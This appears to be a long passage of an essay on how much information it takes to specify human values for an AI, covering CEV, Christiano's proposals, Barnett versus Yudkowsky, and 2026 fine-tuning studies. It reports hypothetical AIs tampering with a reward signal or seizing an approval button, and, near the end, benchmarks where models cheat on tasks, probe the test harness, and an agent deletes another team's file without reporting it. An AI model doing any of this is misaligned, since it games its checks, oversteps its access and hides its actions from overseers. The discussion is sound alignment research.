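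### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, so one reply is to look at how the brain produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this reply using a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants to win Bob's money. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

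Someone who could read Alice's program might be able to tell. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is *below* a half.

This reply gets around the theorem. A brain that contains a reward signal and uses it to learn doesn't look much like a stored list of actions, so the indifferent explanation fits the mechanism badly, and the greedy one fits little better. But the reply works for Alice only because her program has variables with names like "probability of winning". Neurons have no names, so somebody has to decide which activity counts as an estimate, which counts as a goal, and whether a goal the person is ashamed of is a value or a bias.

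In the mouse experiment, for example, mice avoided the chamber where light switched on the isolation neurons, and Liu and colleagues concluded that these neurons produce an unpleasant state. This assumes that animals avoid what they dislike. An anti-rational mouse, which avoids what it most enjoys, would have behaved the same way. Everyone rightly dismisses that possibility, but the reason for dismissing it isn't in the recordings.

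Brain research is therefore most useful when combined with a few modest assumptions of this kind. If we assume that pain is bad for the mouse, for instance, researchers can find the signals that pain produces and look for them elsewhere. This would establish whether many rewards are positive or negative, but it wouldn't settle conflicts between signals, such as Ana's comfort at six and her regret at nine.

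### Asking the simulated people

Asking Ana might seem easier. She would say that she wants to swim but is bad at getting up, and most of us would believe her.

But saying so is also something Ana does, so B already contains her answer, and every pair that fits B predicts it. The greedy explanation is that she says it because saying it is rewarding, and the anti-rational one is that she says it because saying anything else would be better for her. Asking her helps only if one assumes that she knows what she wants and is trying to tell the truth. These assumptions rule out many pairs, and they hold for most people most of the time. But they fail in some familiar cases, such as when a heavy drinker sincerely but wrongly says he could stop tomorrow, and psychologists have found that people are partly blind to their own biases.

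The answers also depend on how the questions are asked. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig reported in 1983 that the order of questions in a survey changes people's replies. Ten questions can come in 3,628,800 orders, so specifying one takes 22 bits. That adds almost nothing to the length of a description, but the people writing it have to choose an order, and their choice may affect the result. They also have to decide what to tell Ana beforehand, how long she gets to reflect, and which answer counts if she contradicts herself. A program could try every order and report the most common answer, but using that rule is also a decision about what her values are.

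### Relying on shared judgements

People routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and they often agree. If Ana told her colleagues the story of her alarm, most of them would conclude that she wanted to swim. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so the colleagues must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and a program could use the same assumptions.

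Byrnes's hypothesis suggests where a few of these assumptions might come from. If the brain interprets other people's feelings with a predictor trained on its own feelings, then everybody starts out assuming that others feel roughly as they would. That rules out the anti-rational explanation. When Ana pulls her hand off a stove, I assume it hurt her, because that is why I would pull mine off. If this assumption is innate, it adds nothing to a description that already includes g, but a program would still have to be instructed to rely on it.

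The assumption also fails in ordinary ways. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that it can lead people to want others to be in situations they would like themselves, rather than situations the others like. People exclude whole groups from sympathy, as slave owners did, and a program that copied people's shared judgements would copy the exclusion.

People agree more about things like stoves than about how to interpret somebody's choices. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A program that uses shared judgements therefore needs a rule for whose judgements count and what to do when they conflict. Ana's colleagues think she failed to get up for something she wanted. Her grandmother may think that Ana needs the sleep because she works five days a week, and that setting the alarm was the mistake.

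## Pointing to values instead of writing them out

Ana's colleagues agree that she wanted to swim, though none of them could write down the rules by which they decided. A specification could leave out those rules and require helping Ana in whatever way her colleagues would recommend. This is an indirect specification, which identifies values by pointing to people, records or a procedure instead of listing the values. Wills can work the same way. A woman who doesn't know which relative will look after her in old age can leave her house "to whoever is caring for me when I die". The phrase has fewer than forty characters, and it can pick out somebody she hasn't met yet. But if two nieces take turns caring for her, the phrase doesn't settle which of them inherits, and the dispute could lead to a lawsuit.

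The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Indirect normativity* is named after this approach to AI. A typical version specifies an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* recommends a similar approach.

### What "meta" means

The complexity-of-value thesis doesn't count against indirect specifications, because it denies only that there is a simple "non-meta" solution. Replying to a reader of Arbital's entry on the thesis, Yudkowsky explained that a meta solution is anything that adds a level of indirection. His examples include an AI that learns from labelled cases and asks people about the ambiguous ones, and an AI that models people's minds to work out what they mean by an instruction. In a non-meta solution, a programmer decides what the one true goal is and writes it into the code.

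The exclusion makes sense because an AI that can keep observing humans can get most of the information from them. Yudkowsky points out in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (2017) that all the complexity of value must already be inside human brains, since people can't talk about things their brains don't point to. He therefore distinguishes the complexity of human values from the length of the shortest program that would get an advanced AI to learn them. For limited tasks, such as making a single strawberry with nanotechnology and then stopping, he sees no strong reason to think that program would be long.

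But in 2017 he also thought that nobody had proposed satisfactory pseudocode for such a program, even in principle. In his simple example of what goes wrong, an AI follows a one-line rule to pursue goal 1 if a signal from its users reads 1, and goal 2 if it reads 2. Suppose the AI can score 0.9 on the first goal but only 0.4 on the second, and the users send a 2. The AI then gains 0.5 by tampering with the signal so that it reads 1, while still following the rule exactly.

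Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was the commenter who imagined humans certain that they wanted only diamond. He cared about whether people are ready to commit to one specification, not how complex their values are. I think he is right that confidence matters separately from length. Someone who had a correct 200-byte program for human values, but was only 60% sure of it, would still want an AI that could find out if the program was wrong.

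Besides the choice of goals, people could perhaps also leave it to an AI to work out the right theory of how to make decisions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano is not yet convinced that they can't.

### What the records have to contain

Let D be a collection of records of human life, such as books, court judgments, chat logs and perhaps brain scans. Suppose a pointer q, run on a computer that has D, prints the values v. Then

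K(v|D) ≤ |q| + c.

A reader of *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* suggested that the complexity of human values given a snapshot of the internet is much lower than K(v), their complexity without that data, and more relevant to an AI whose goals come from such data.

That is plausible, but a pointer can only refer to information that the records contain. Up to small logarithmic terms, K(v|D) is at least K(v) − K(D). If K(v) were 10 megabytes and D were a diary that compresses to one megabyte, the pointer would have to be at least about nine megabytes long.

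*Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a case in which a short pointer works. A small program, α, reads the code of a much larger program that controls an agent. It looks for a reward function and a planner that uses it. If α can verify that the agent chooses its actions this way, it prints the reward function. Otherwise it prints a reward of zero for everything. The reward function might take up a gigabyte and α a few kilobytes. No such program can work on every agent, because no program can decide questions like this about all possible code. The program α would also probably get nothing from a brain, where nobody has found a reward function and a planner so clearly separated.

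Written records are more useful here than brain tissue alone because they include people's opinions about each other's mistakes. According to *Normative assumptions*, almost everybody agrees that anchoring, the effect that made people's bids depend on their social security numbers, is a bias and not a human value. So D contains many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer must add. A pointer can use these assumptions, but it has to include a short instruction telling the reader to adopt them.

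The records also have to contain enough information to settle the cases that matter. If everything people have ever written determined 950 bytes of Yudkowsky's imaginary 1000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the remaining 50 bytes, or 400 bits, would leave about 2.6 × 10^120 definitions that fit the records equally well.

Some future cases may have no precedent. Suppose a company makes a working copy of an accountant's mind, has it do some work, and then deletes it. Human records include laws against murder, a general habit of deleting drafts, and some novels about copied minds, but no experience of living with such a practice. A pointer to what people have written may therefore not settle whether the deletion is wrong. A pointer to what people would conclude if they thought it through may settle it, but then somebody has to define "thinking it through".

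### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to point to human values is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He chooses box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

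In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that reads Fred's mind finds that his real reason is hatred, but also that he sincerely believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to stop hating anyone. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

CEV applies this to everyone at once. It is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were and had grown up further together, to the extent that the results agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, because agreement isn't decided by majority vote. If the extrapolation is too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

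The full definition of CEV has about 300 characters, half as many as Frankena's list of intrinsic goods. Both are short because the reader has to supply the meaning. Yudkowsky describes the central step of the procedure as "something complicated". He adds that people could call a procedure "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced a person with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* concedes that terms like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden themselves. It suggests that programmers might first need an AI that has learned to understand what the programmers mean, and could then tell it to carry out CEV.

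CEV also needs a great deal of input. Yudkowsky mentions a complete readout of a person's brain state, or an approximate model of the mind. Listing the connections in one brain would take 350 terabytes, so lists for 8 billion people would take about 3 × 10^24 bytes. This data doesn't add to K(v|D), because it is part of D, but somebody would have to collect it.

The amount of computation depends on how long people get to think. At Cotra's rate, a thousand years of thought by one person takes about 3 × 10^25 operations, a fortieth of the largest AI training run of 2026. For 8 billion people, the total is 2.5 × 10^35, or about 200 million such runs. An AI could skip most of that computation if it could predict where the thinking leads. Yudkowsky asks only for what is predictable, and some of it is easy to predict. For example, Fred wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips,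 even though he has never heard of either.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could be used to work out which procedure people would prefer, and that procedure could then replace it. This requires the initial version to work fairly well already. Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each of which would select itself if used to make the same choice. Two teams could therefore both implement CEV carefully and produce different futures.

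People might also disagree. Arbital proposes that the AI act where they agree, for example by keeping them from being turned into paperclips, and not interfere where they differ, as with pizza toppings. If the AI finds no agreement, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of extrapolation and should reconsider it. But they can't safely do this a dozen times, because the definition that finally seemed to work would probably be the first whose flaws they couldn't see.

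Looking at the output isn't a reliable test either. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks who had built a CEV machine. If they had checked its plans, they would have been horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle and might have overruled it. But if they had refused on principle to look, they could have missed a programming error that turned their world into paperclips.

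Somebody also has to decide whose volitions count. Arbital proposes everyone now alive. A commenter lists four alternatives: weighting people by their current influence, including everyone who has ever lived, including every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, or including future generations. Choosing one of these five rules takes less than three bits. Arbital's best argument for a narrow rule is that it is easier to correct. If living people would decide on reflection that animals should have a say, the procedure will give animals one, whereas including animals from the start might be a mistake that nobody could undo.

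The rule for combining volitions takes few bits too, and a wrong choice could be disastrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once suggested a kind of parliament in which delegates bargain, and each has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that one delegate in a hundred really wants to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99 value a good future at 1, an empty universe at 0 and the hell at −100. If the talks fail, they can expect

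0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would therefore be better off letting the one delegate use all the world's resources as he likes, as long as he doesn't hurt anybody. Thomas Cederborg noticed this problem, and Yudkowsky added it to the Arbital entry in 2023. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't clever enough to implement CEV. So a specification can be fragile even when nearly all the information comes from elsewhere, because the few bits in the pointer determine how the AI uses the rest.

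### A person in a simulated room

In 2012 Christiano tried to define values so precisely that a computer could calculate them in principle. His definition works roughly like this:

1. Record how a particular person responds to many inputs, and find the simplest program that reproduces the record. This program is the model of the person.
2. Put the model in a simulated environment with an immensely powerful computer, and let it study and think for as long as it needs.
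3. Take the number that the process finally produces as the AI's utility, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

Everything in this definition except the record is short. The programmer describes a room, a computer and some instructions, and "simplest program" has an exact mathematical definition. Nobody has to define "fair" or "good", because the simulated person can spend a century working out what those words mean. That was much of the appeal for Christiano, who wanted to leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He thought a precise definition, even a flawed one, would let people make precise objections, but he didn't recommend giving these values to a real AI.

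The first step faces Christiano's own objection from 2011, that the shortest program for a person may be a description of the whole universe. He adds that if some agent with far greater resources is simulating the person, the shortest description may describe the simulator. Both programs would reproduce the record perfectly, but the second step puts the model in surroundings unlike anything in the record, where it might behave nothing like the person.

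A longer record helps, because each unpredictable bit of behaviour rules out about half of the programs that still fit. Listing one brain's connections takes 2.8 × 10^15 bits, so identifying that brain from its behaviour alone would take about that many bits of behaviour. At ten bits a word and 150 words a minute, the person would have to talk without a break for 3.5 million years. Christiano's definition accepts any model that makes the same judgements, and the physical details of a brain make little difference to those, so it needs far less behaviour, though nobody knows how much less.

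The definition fixes a number that nobody can calculate, because no program can compute K and the computer in the simulated room is far more powerful than any real one. The same is true of the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, where anyone's best guess has a one in ten chance of being right. But people can do better than guess about the simulated person, who is very unlikely to conclude that everybody should die. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as we are could reason about the definition this way too, perhaps by watching people or asking them, but he wasn't sure that it would.

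A person who isn't very bright might also never get anywhere in the room, and critics worry that such strange surroundings could twist even a sensible person in ways nobody can foresee. Another worry is that the person will study the AI while deciding on the final number, which gives the AI a reason to behave in whatever way leads the person to pick an easy goal. One proposed defence is to keep the AI out of the simulation until the person knows how to deal with it safely.

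Christiano later proposed that real people do the thinking, outside the simulation. The AI protects them while they make up their minds, and at the end they score what it has achieved. To stop the AI from raising its score by changing the people, they also judge, at short intervals such as an hour, how much value they would lose by being replaced with the person they have just become. The AI's utility is the product of all these scores. If it kills somebody and puts a robot in their place, that hour scores zero, and so does the whole product. Small losses also accumulate, so a loss of one part in 100,000 an hour reduces the product to 42% in ten years. Christiano expected many problems with this way of combining the scores. This proposal avoids the impossible calculation, but the AI has to act for years before anyone can tell it the final score.

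### Twenty books for a zookeeper

CEV and the simulated room both leave the reader a lot to work out. Roger Dearnaley estimates in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* that a capable reader would in practice need 10^8 to 10^12 bytes of written material.

The low estimate is based on zookeeping. Zookeepers keep most species alive, and breed most of them, without simulating their cells. Dearnaley thinks an AI with human-level ability could do the same for one species after reading about ten 1000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine. Those books would take up around 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with good illustrations.

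Dearnaley gets a similar figure from parents. A handful of good books on parenting, about 10 megabytes, can make a noticeable difference to how well people raise their children, so he puts everything parents learn about raising children at roughly 100 megabytes. Parents can also imagine how a child will react, partly by instinct. In place of this ability, he gives the AI a language model that can simulate people's answers, and he doesn't count its size because developers would build one anyway. The textbooks at the high end come to between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte.

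Dearnaley wants to know how much an AI needs at the start to look after people tolerably and keep learning from their complaints. That is closer to K^T(s|r), where s is any starting specification that is good enough, r is what the AI already knows, and T is the computing time available to it. Despite the post's title, he doesn't estimate K(v), and he says explicitly that he isn't measuring a final model of human values, which he suspects would be "truly vast" in any usable form.

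K(v) could therefore be above this range, because the range leaves out r and covers only a beginning, or below it, because a much shorter program might produce the same material slowly.

Dearnaley uses a thought experiment to test the idea that outsiders could use such material. Humans find a planet whose intelligent species has wiped itself out but left its libraries and internet behind. The humans grow a new generation of the aliens in artificial wombs and raise it with remote-controlled puppets, following the aliens' books on parenting. Human instincts about children would often be wrong here, so the humans would have to rely almost entirely on the records and the children's own protests. Dearnaley puts the chance of an early disaster, such as poisoning all the children, below 10%. He thinks it more likely than not that the humans would soon do better than abusive alien parents.

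These are guesses, and the thought experiment assumes readers who want the children to thrive. But it makes it seem reasonable that, as he argues, most errors in such a library wouldn't be fatal. A doctor who knows 99.99% of a textbook but believes that strychnine cures colds is dangerous, though most pages of most textbooks deal with things that matter much less. Dearnaley admits that zoo animals don't live especially well, and he would accept that standard only as a start.

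He also suggests replacing many of the books with a list of trusted titles and a way to translate them into the AI's concepts. An ISBN, the number that identifies a book, takes about 31 bits, so a list of 10,000 books would fit in 39 kilobytes, less than half the size of .kkrieger. The translation would have to ensure, for example, that the AI's concept of a healthy child matches a paediatrician's. Dearnaley doesn't estimate how long the translation would be.

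## From description length to the difficulty of aligning an AI

An AI that had read and understood all of Dearnaley's books would know how to look after children, but it might not want to. On Arbital, Yudkowsky expects the complexity of human values to make it hard to give an AI the right motives too, because niceness takes a lot of work to specify. He argues that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if an AI that pursued the right things needed hardly more code than one that made as much diamond as possible.

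### The argument step by step

In the discussion under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a commenter wrote out the argument from complexity to difficulty as a numbered list. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. People who try to specify by hand what they want fail.
2. So what they want is algorithmically complex.
3. An AI gets its goals from some process, such as training, which makes some goals more probable than others.
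4. People want to shift those probabilities towards their own values.
5. Nobody knows how to shift them towards anything specific.
6. Without such a shift, the process probably favours simple goals, so any particular complex goal is improbable.
7. An AI is therefore unlikely to have human values.

If "complex" means a large K(v), the first claim only weakly supports the second, for the same reason that philosophers' failure to define justice is weak evidence against a short generator.

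Several of the premises don't involve description length. Even if human values could be described in a few sentences, training would still produce some goals more often than others, and people might not know how to influence which goals it produces.

Length matters for the claim that an unguided process favours simple goals, and the relevant length depends on what the AI has learned by the time its goals form. If they form before it has seen any data about people, that length is K(v). If they form while it learns from human writing, it is closer to K(v|D), where D is the training data. If they form in a network that has already learned from D, it is K(v|θ), where θ stands for the network's weights. A training program turns D into θ, so

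K(v|D) ≤ K(v|θ) + t + c,

where t is the length of the training program, including its random seed. Values that are short relative to a trained network are therefore also short relative to its data, give or take perhaps 100 kilobytes. The reverse can fail, because training discards most of what is in the text.

The commenter's list refers to absolute algorithmic complexity, K(v). But developers of current AI first train a network to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then train it to behave in particular ways. The second stage starts from weights that already contain concepts such as cruelty and consent. If that stage favours small changes, it favours goals with short descriptions relative to θ.

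It isn't clear that training favours short programs in the absolute sense. Shaw and colleagues rewarded their network for a short description, but its description was still about 3,000 times as long as that of their hand-built solution.

### How much the length matters

Another commenter replied that if nobody can steer the process that picks an AI's goals, the complexity of human values hardly matters. Suppose the process picks goals at random, and a goal that takes N bits to describe has probability 2^−N. If human values take 10 megabytes to describe, the chance of getting them is about one in 10^24,000,000. If they take only 25 bytes, the chance is far higher, but at about one in 10^60 it is still negligible.

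The same commenter suggested a version in which complexity would matter. Suppose people can partly control the AI's goals, and a preference for simplicity determines the rest. To quantify this, say that training provides m bits of control if it keeps the right goal and eliminates wrong ones until their total probability is 2^−m. The odds in favour of the right goal are then 2^(m−N) to 1. With 1000 bits of control, the odds are about 1000 to 1 in favour of the right goal if it takes 990 bits to describe, and about 1000 to 1 against it if it takes 1010.

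A person who says which of two answers is better provides at most one bit, so a million such comparisons provide at most 125 kilobytes. That is far too little if N is K(v) and K(v) is several megabytes, but it could be plenty if N is K(v|θ).

Those bits help only if they distinguish the right goal from the wrong ones. An AI that wants to do good and an AI that wants high marks from its graders may give the same answer to every question in training, and then no number of comparisons can distinguish them. The choice between them would then depend on a preference for simplicity. If the description of wanting high marks were ten bits shorter relative to θ than the description of wanting to do good, wanting high marks would be 1,024 times as probable.

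One LessWrong commenter thinks human values could be specified with less hard-coded information than a hundred fuzzy face detectors would need, but still expects AIs to learn competence more easily than good values. Almost any complicated long-term reward encourages competence, but the process that generates the rewards is probably at least as simple a goal as the values themselves. This version of the argument depends on the difference between the description lengths of that process and the values, which may both be small, and nobody has measured that difference.

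### Barnett's argument from language models

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong contributor, argued that language models had made one part of the problem, value specification, much easier than Yudkowsky and his institute had expected. Barnett describes value specification as producing an explicit function that judges outcomes much as ordinary people would, and he thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to providing one. If someone asks such a model whether to blow up a burning building to get an old woman out, it gives the answer the child with the Outcome Pump would have wanted.

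Barnett distinguishes a function like this from an AI that merely understands human values. Such an AI might lie about them or say nothing, so people couldn't use it to score outcomes, but they can use a model that answers honestly. The AI they build then only has to care about what the function returns, and a reference to the function is short even if the function is long.

Yudkowsky wrote in a May 2024 note that his old post concerns what an AI must *want*. He was responding to people who presented the post as a claim that a superintelligence could not understand human values. Barnett wasn't sure whether the note was about him, but replied that he had never attributed that claim to Yudkowsky's institute. He accepted the post's literal point but disputed the larger argument that the complexity of human values makes it hard to get an AI to care about them. He quoted the Arbital passage about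 niceness as evidence that Yudkowsky had made that argument.

Yudkowsky answered that a perfect evaluator in a black box might help with some approaches, but would not change the complexity of what has to go inside the AI. He added that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as a physical thing. If that thing is a person who presses a button when an outcome is good, the AI could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button, much as the AI in his 2017 example could tamper with its users' signal.

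Barnett is more optimistic about supervision. He thinks the supervisor will nearly always stay in control, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and people can monitor an AI with the help of tools that have no goals of their own.

Barnett has the better case on description length. If θ contains a program that scores outcomes, a program that picks the action with the best score is only slightly longer. Another participant similarly argued that algorithmic complexity corresponds to how hard something is to learn to predict. It therefore can't explain why wanting something should be harder to teach than predicting it. Yudkowsky's button is a stronger argument, but it doesn't depend on how long a description of human values is. "Do what the person approves of" and "get the button pressed" are both short goals, and the problem is getting the AI to adopt the right one.

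A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky compared the problem to breeding cells. Alice wants a cow stem cell that will grow into meat in a vat, and she estimates that it needs about 500 genetic changes. Bob has a computer program that scores how well any genome would do this, so he says the target is now simple to describe. Alice agrees that she could describe it in a line of code, but she still has no way to get those 500 changes into a cell, which was the difficulty she had been talking about. Someone objected that the comparison fits only if nobody can use what a network knows to direct its behaviour, and that several plausible plans for doing so now exist.

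Another participant granted that values might be complex for an ordinary computer but simple relative to everything an AI has seen, in which case complexity would not be a great obstacle. But they didn't expect this to be true, and thought language models had so far provided little evidence about whether their concepts of value are compact or correct. Somebody replied that models must have human concepts to understand human text so well.

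Barnett and Yudkowsky agree that an AI can understand human values without wanting to promote them, but they disagree about how much a usable evaluator helps. Barnett thinks it goes a long way towards solving the specification problem but leaves the rest of alignment unsolved. Yudkowsky thinks plans built on such an evaluator would still be too hard to carry out, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen target.

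### How little it takes to change a trained model

Barnett's position depends on K(v|θ) being small. Researchers have measured similar quantities for skills. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T, given a trained network, as

C(T_δ|θ) = min { |P| : P scores at least δ on T when it can use θ }.

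As with K, they could find only upper bounds. They looked for short programs that contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples on which to retrain the network, or a small set of extra weights. Code in standard Python libraries doesn't count towards a program's length.

Their largest network was Olmo3-32B, which has 32 billion weights. With a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, it solved 72.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. Without such a program, the networks they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. With a 151-kilobyte program, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the score of a smaller network, Olmo3-7B, from 22.63 to 34.43 on a standard measure of agreement with human translations.

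Most of the information was in the pretrained weights. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to Olmo3-7B with random weights, the best score on the arithmetic problems was 1.1%. The best score was 67.6% after pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text.

Some networks needed far longer programs to reach their best performance. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, kept improving on the arithmetic problems until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After its developers trained it further (post-training), programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. This may be partly because the post-training included practice examples for the same tests.

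In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the change to 26 bytes. They kept all the weights of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed and trained just 13 numbers, which control how much of certain fixed random patterns to add throughout the network. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K. The paper reports its score before training as 76% in one part and 88.2% in another, so the gain may be as little as three points. The effect is clearer on harder problems. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

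Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take up 208 bits, but finding them took much more information. On GSM8K, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time. Each of these 90,000 attempts was marked right or wrong, so the marks could supply up to 90,000 bits. When Morris and colleagues trained the 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83% accuracy. They suggest that a model learning by imitation has to absorb irrelevant details of the solutions, while a mark depends only on whether the answer is correct.

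These results are about bringing out skills that a network already largely has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes this from teaching new skills by measuring how much generally useful information a network absorbs in training. A network that already has the parts of a skill absorbs less from each additional example than one that has to learn the concepts from scratch. So 545 bytes could plausibly be enough to get a network to use the arithmetic it knows, but not to teach it arithmetic. Barnett's argument similarly requires that a short description be enough to get a network to use the values it knows.

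*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence about values themselves. It describes an attempt to put the values of a desired persona into a network from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the network scored 52.1% on a test of agreement with a written constitution, against 49.3% for an ordinary network, a difference that could easily be chance. After post-training, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. The persona's values seem to have been in the weights before post-training, but they had little effect on the network's answers until then.

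Other values are harder to shift. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ranks interventions by the resources they require and looks for the least demanding one that shifts each of ten basic values in a model's answers. A prompt is enough for some values. But in Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, prompts weren't enough to shift "power" and "tradition", and for the values that were hardest to shift, even partial retraining wasn't enough and a new round of pretraining was needed. The researchers measured answers to questions, so their results don't show how the models would act. Still, the results make it risky to assume that because 26 bytes were enough for arithmetic, they would be enough for every value.

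Developers have become better at steering how AI models behave, which counts against the premise that nobody knows how to do it. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a violation rate of about 15% against the company's constitution for its models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic trained to follow the constitution, had a rate of 1.9%. Better training in general probably explains part of the improvement, since Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 7.3% without special training on the constitution.

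A small change can also make a model worse, for example when training on bad code leads to emergent misalignment. If human values are a few hundred bits away from a trained network, some very bad goals probably are too.

### What a prompt is worth

Prompts change what a model does without changing its weights. To measure what a prompt is worth towards a particular text z, Pass starts from Kolmogorov complexity but replaces the universal computer with the language model itself. A "program" is then a record of the random choices that lead the model to write z, and the shortest one is less than two bits longer than −log₂ P(z), where P(z) is the probability that the model writes z. For a model that answers without thinking first, the value of a prompt p is

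log₂ [ P(z|p) / P(z) ].

A model that thinks before it answers can make up for a missing hint by thinking longer, so Pass charges for thinking in the way Levin charges for running time. He samples a chain of thought H and finds the best point at which to stop it:

min over t of { −log₂ P(z | first t tokens of H) + log₂ κ(t) }.

Here κ(t) is the cost of an attempt with t tokens of thinking. He takes the median over many sampled chains. The prompt's value is the median without the prompt minus the median with it.

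Suppose a model typically needs 800 tokens of thought to have a 1 in 1024 chance of writing a certain proof, and a hint gives it a 1 in 4 chance after 100 tokens. If we count only thinking tokens, reproducing the proof takes about 819,200 tokens without the hint and 400 with it. The ratio is 2048, or 2^11, so the hint is worth 11 bits. Eight of those bits come from the better odds and three from the shorter thinking.

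Pass tried the measure on twelve GSM8K problems with a small model of 1.5 billion weights. In one problem, Cohen sees 300 birds at a lake, the number doubles on the second day and falls by 200 on the third, and the model has to give the three-day total, 1300. The hint was the first step of a correct solution, which in this problem is that there were 600 birds on the second day. Pass put the hint at the start of the model's thinking and sampled 64 chains of thought with it and 64 without.

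The hint was clearly valuable in six of the twelve problems. In the others its effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, even though every hint was correct. In five of the six successes, the hint made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer at once, and helped only when the model could keep thinking. When Pass counted thinking at the much lower rate for reading text, several hints lost nearly all their value, which suggests they mainly saved time. The experiment is too small to support conclusions about prompts in general, and Pass presents it only as an illustration.

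The measure works for any chosen text z, including a useless one. If a prompt contains a random 40-letter password and the model copies it reliably, the prompt is worth about 188 bits towards producing that password. The same goes for statements about values. A prompt can make it take billions of times less work to get a model to write "I will not look up the answer", and the model may still look up the answer a minute later. Pass's bits measure the work needed to produce a declared text, not whether the model has adopted a value.

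### Models that break rules they can read

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether a prompt could stop models from cheating. He gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks that each required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. When the prompt didn't warn against cheating, all but one model cheated, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating.

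He then told the models, in fewer than a hundred characters, to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution online. The harshest version also listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions. With web searches forbidden, the cheating shifted towards probing the system that ran the test.

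It is hard to be sure that a model understood a rule it broke. When researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models called those attempts wrong less than half the time. They often said the attempts were allowed, and may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation when the prompt lists each forbidden action.

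Newer models cheat at very different rates. In the December 2026 results of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

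Gray Swan's figures don't show whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong, and the one that deleted the file may only have been careless. But every model faced the same scenarios, so the length of the rules can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Differences in ability may explain some of it, and how the developers trained the models probably explains much of the rest. The low rate is good evidence that training can make cheating rare in tests like these, but it would be just as low for an agent that avoided cheating only where it expected someone to check.
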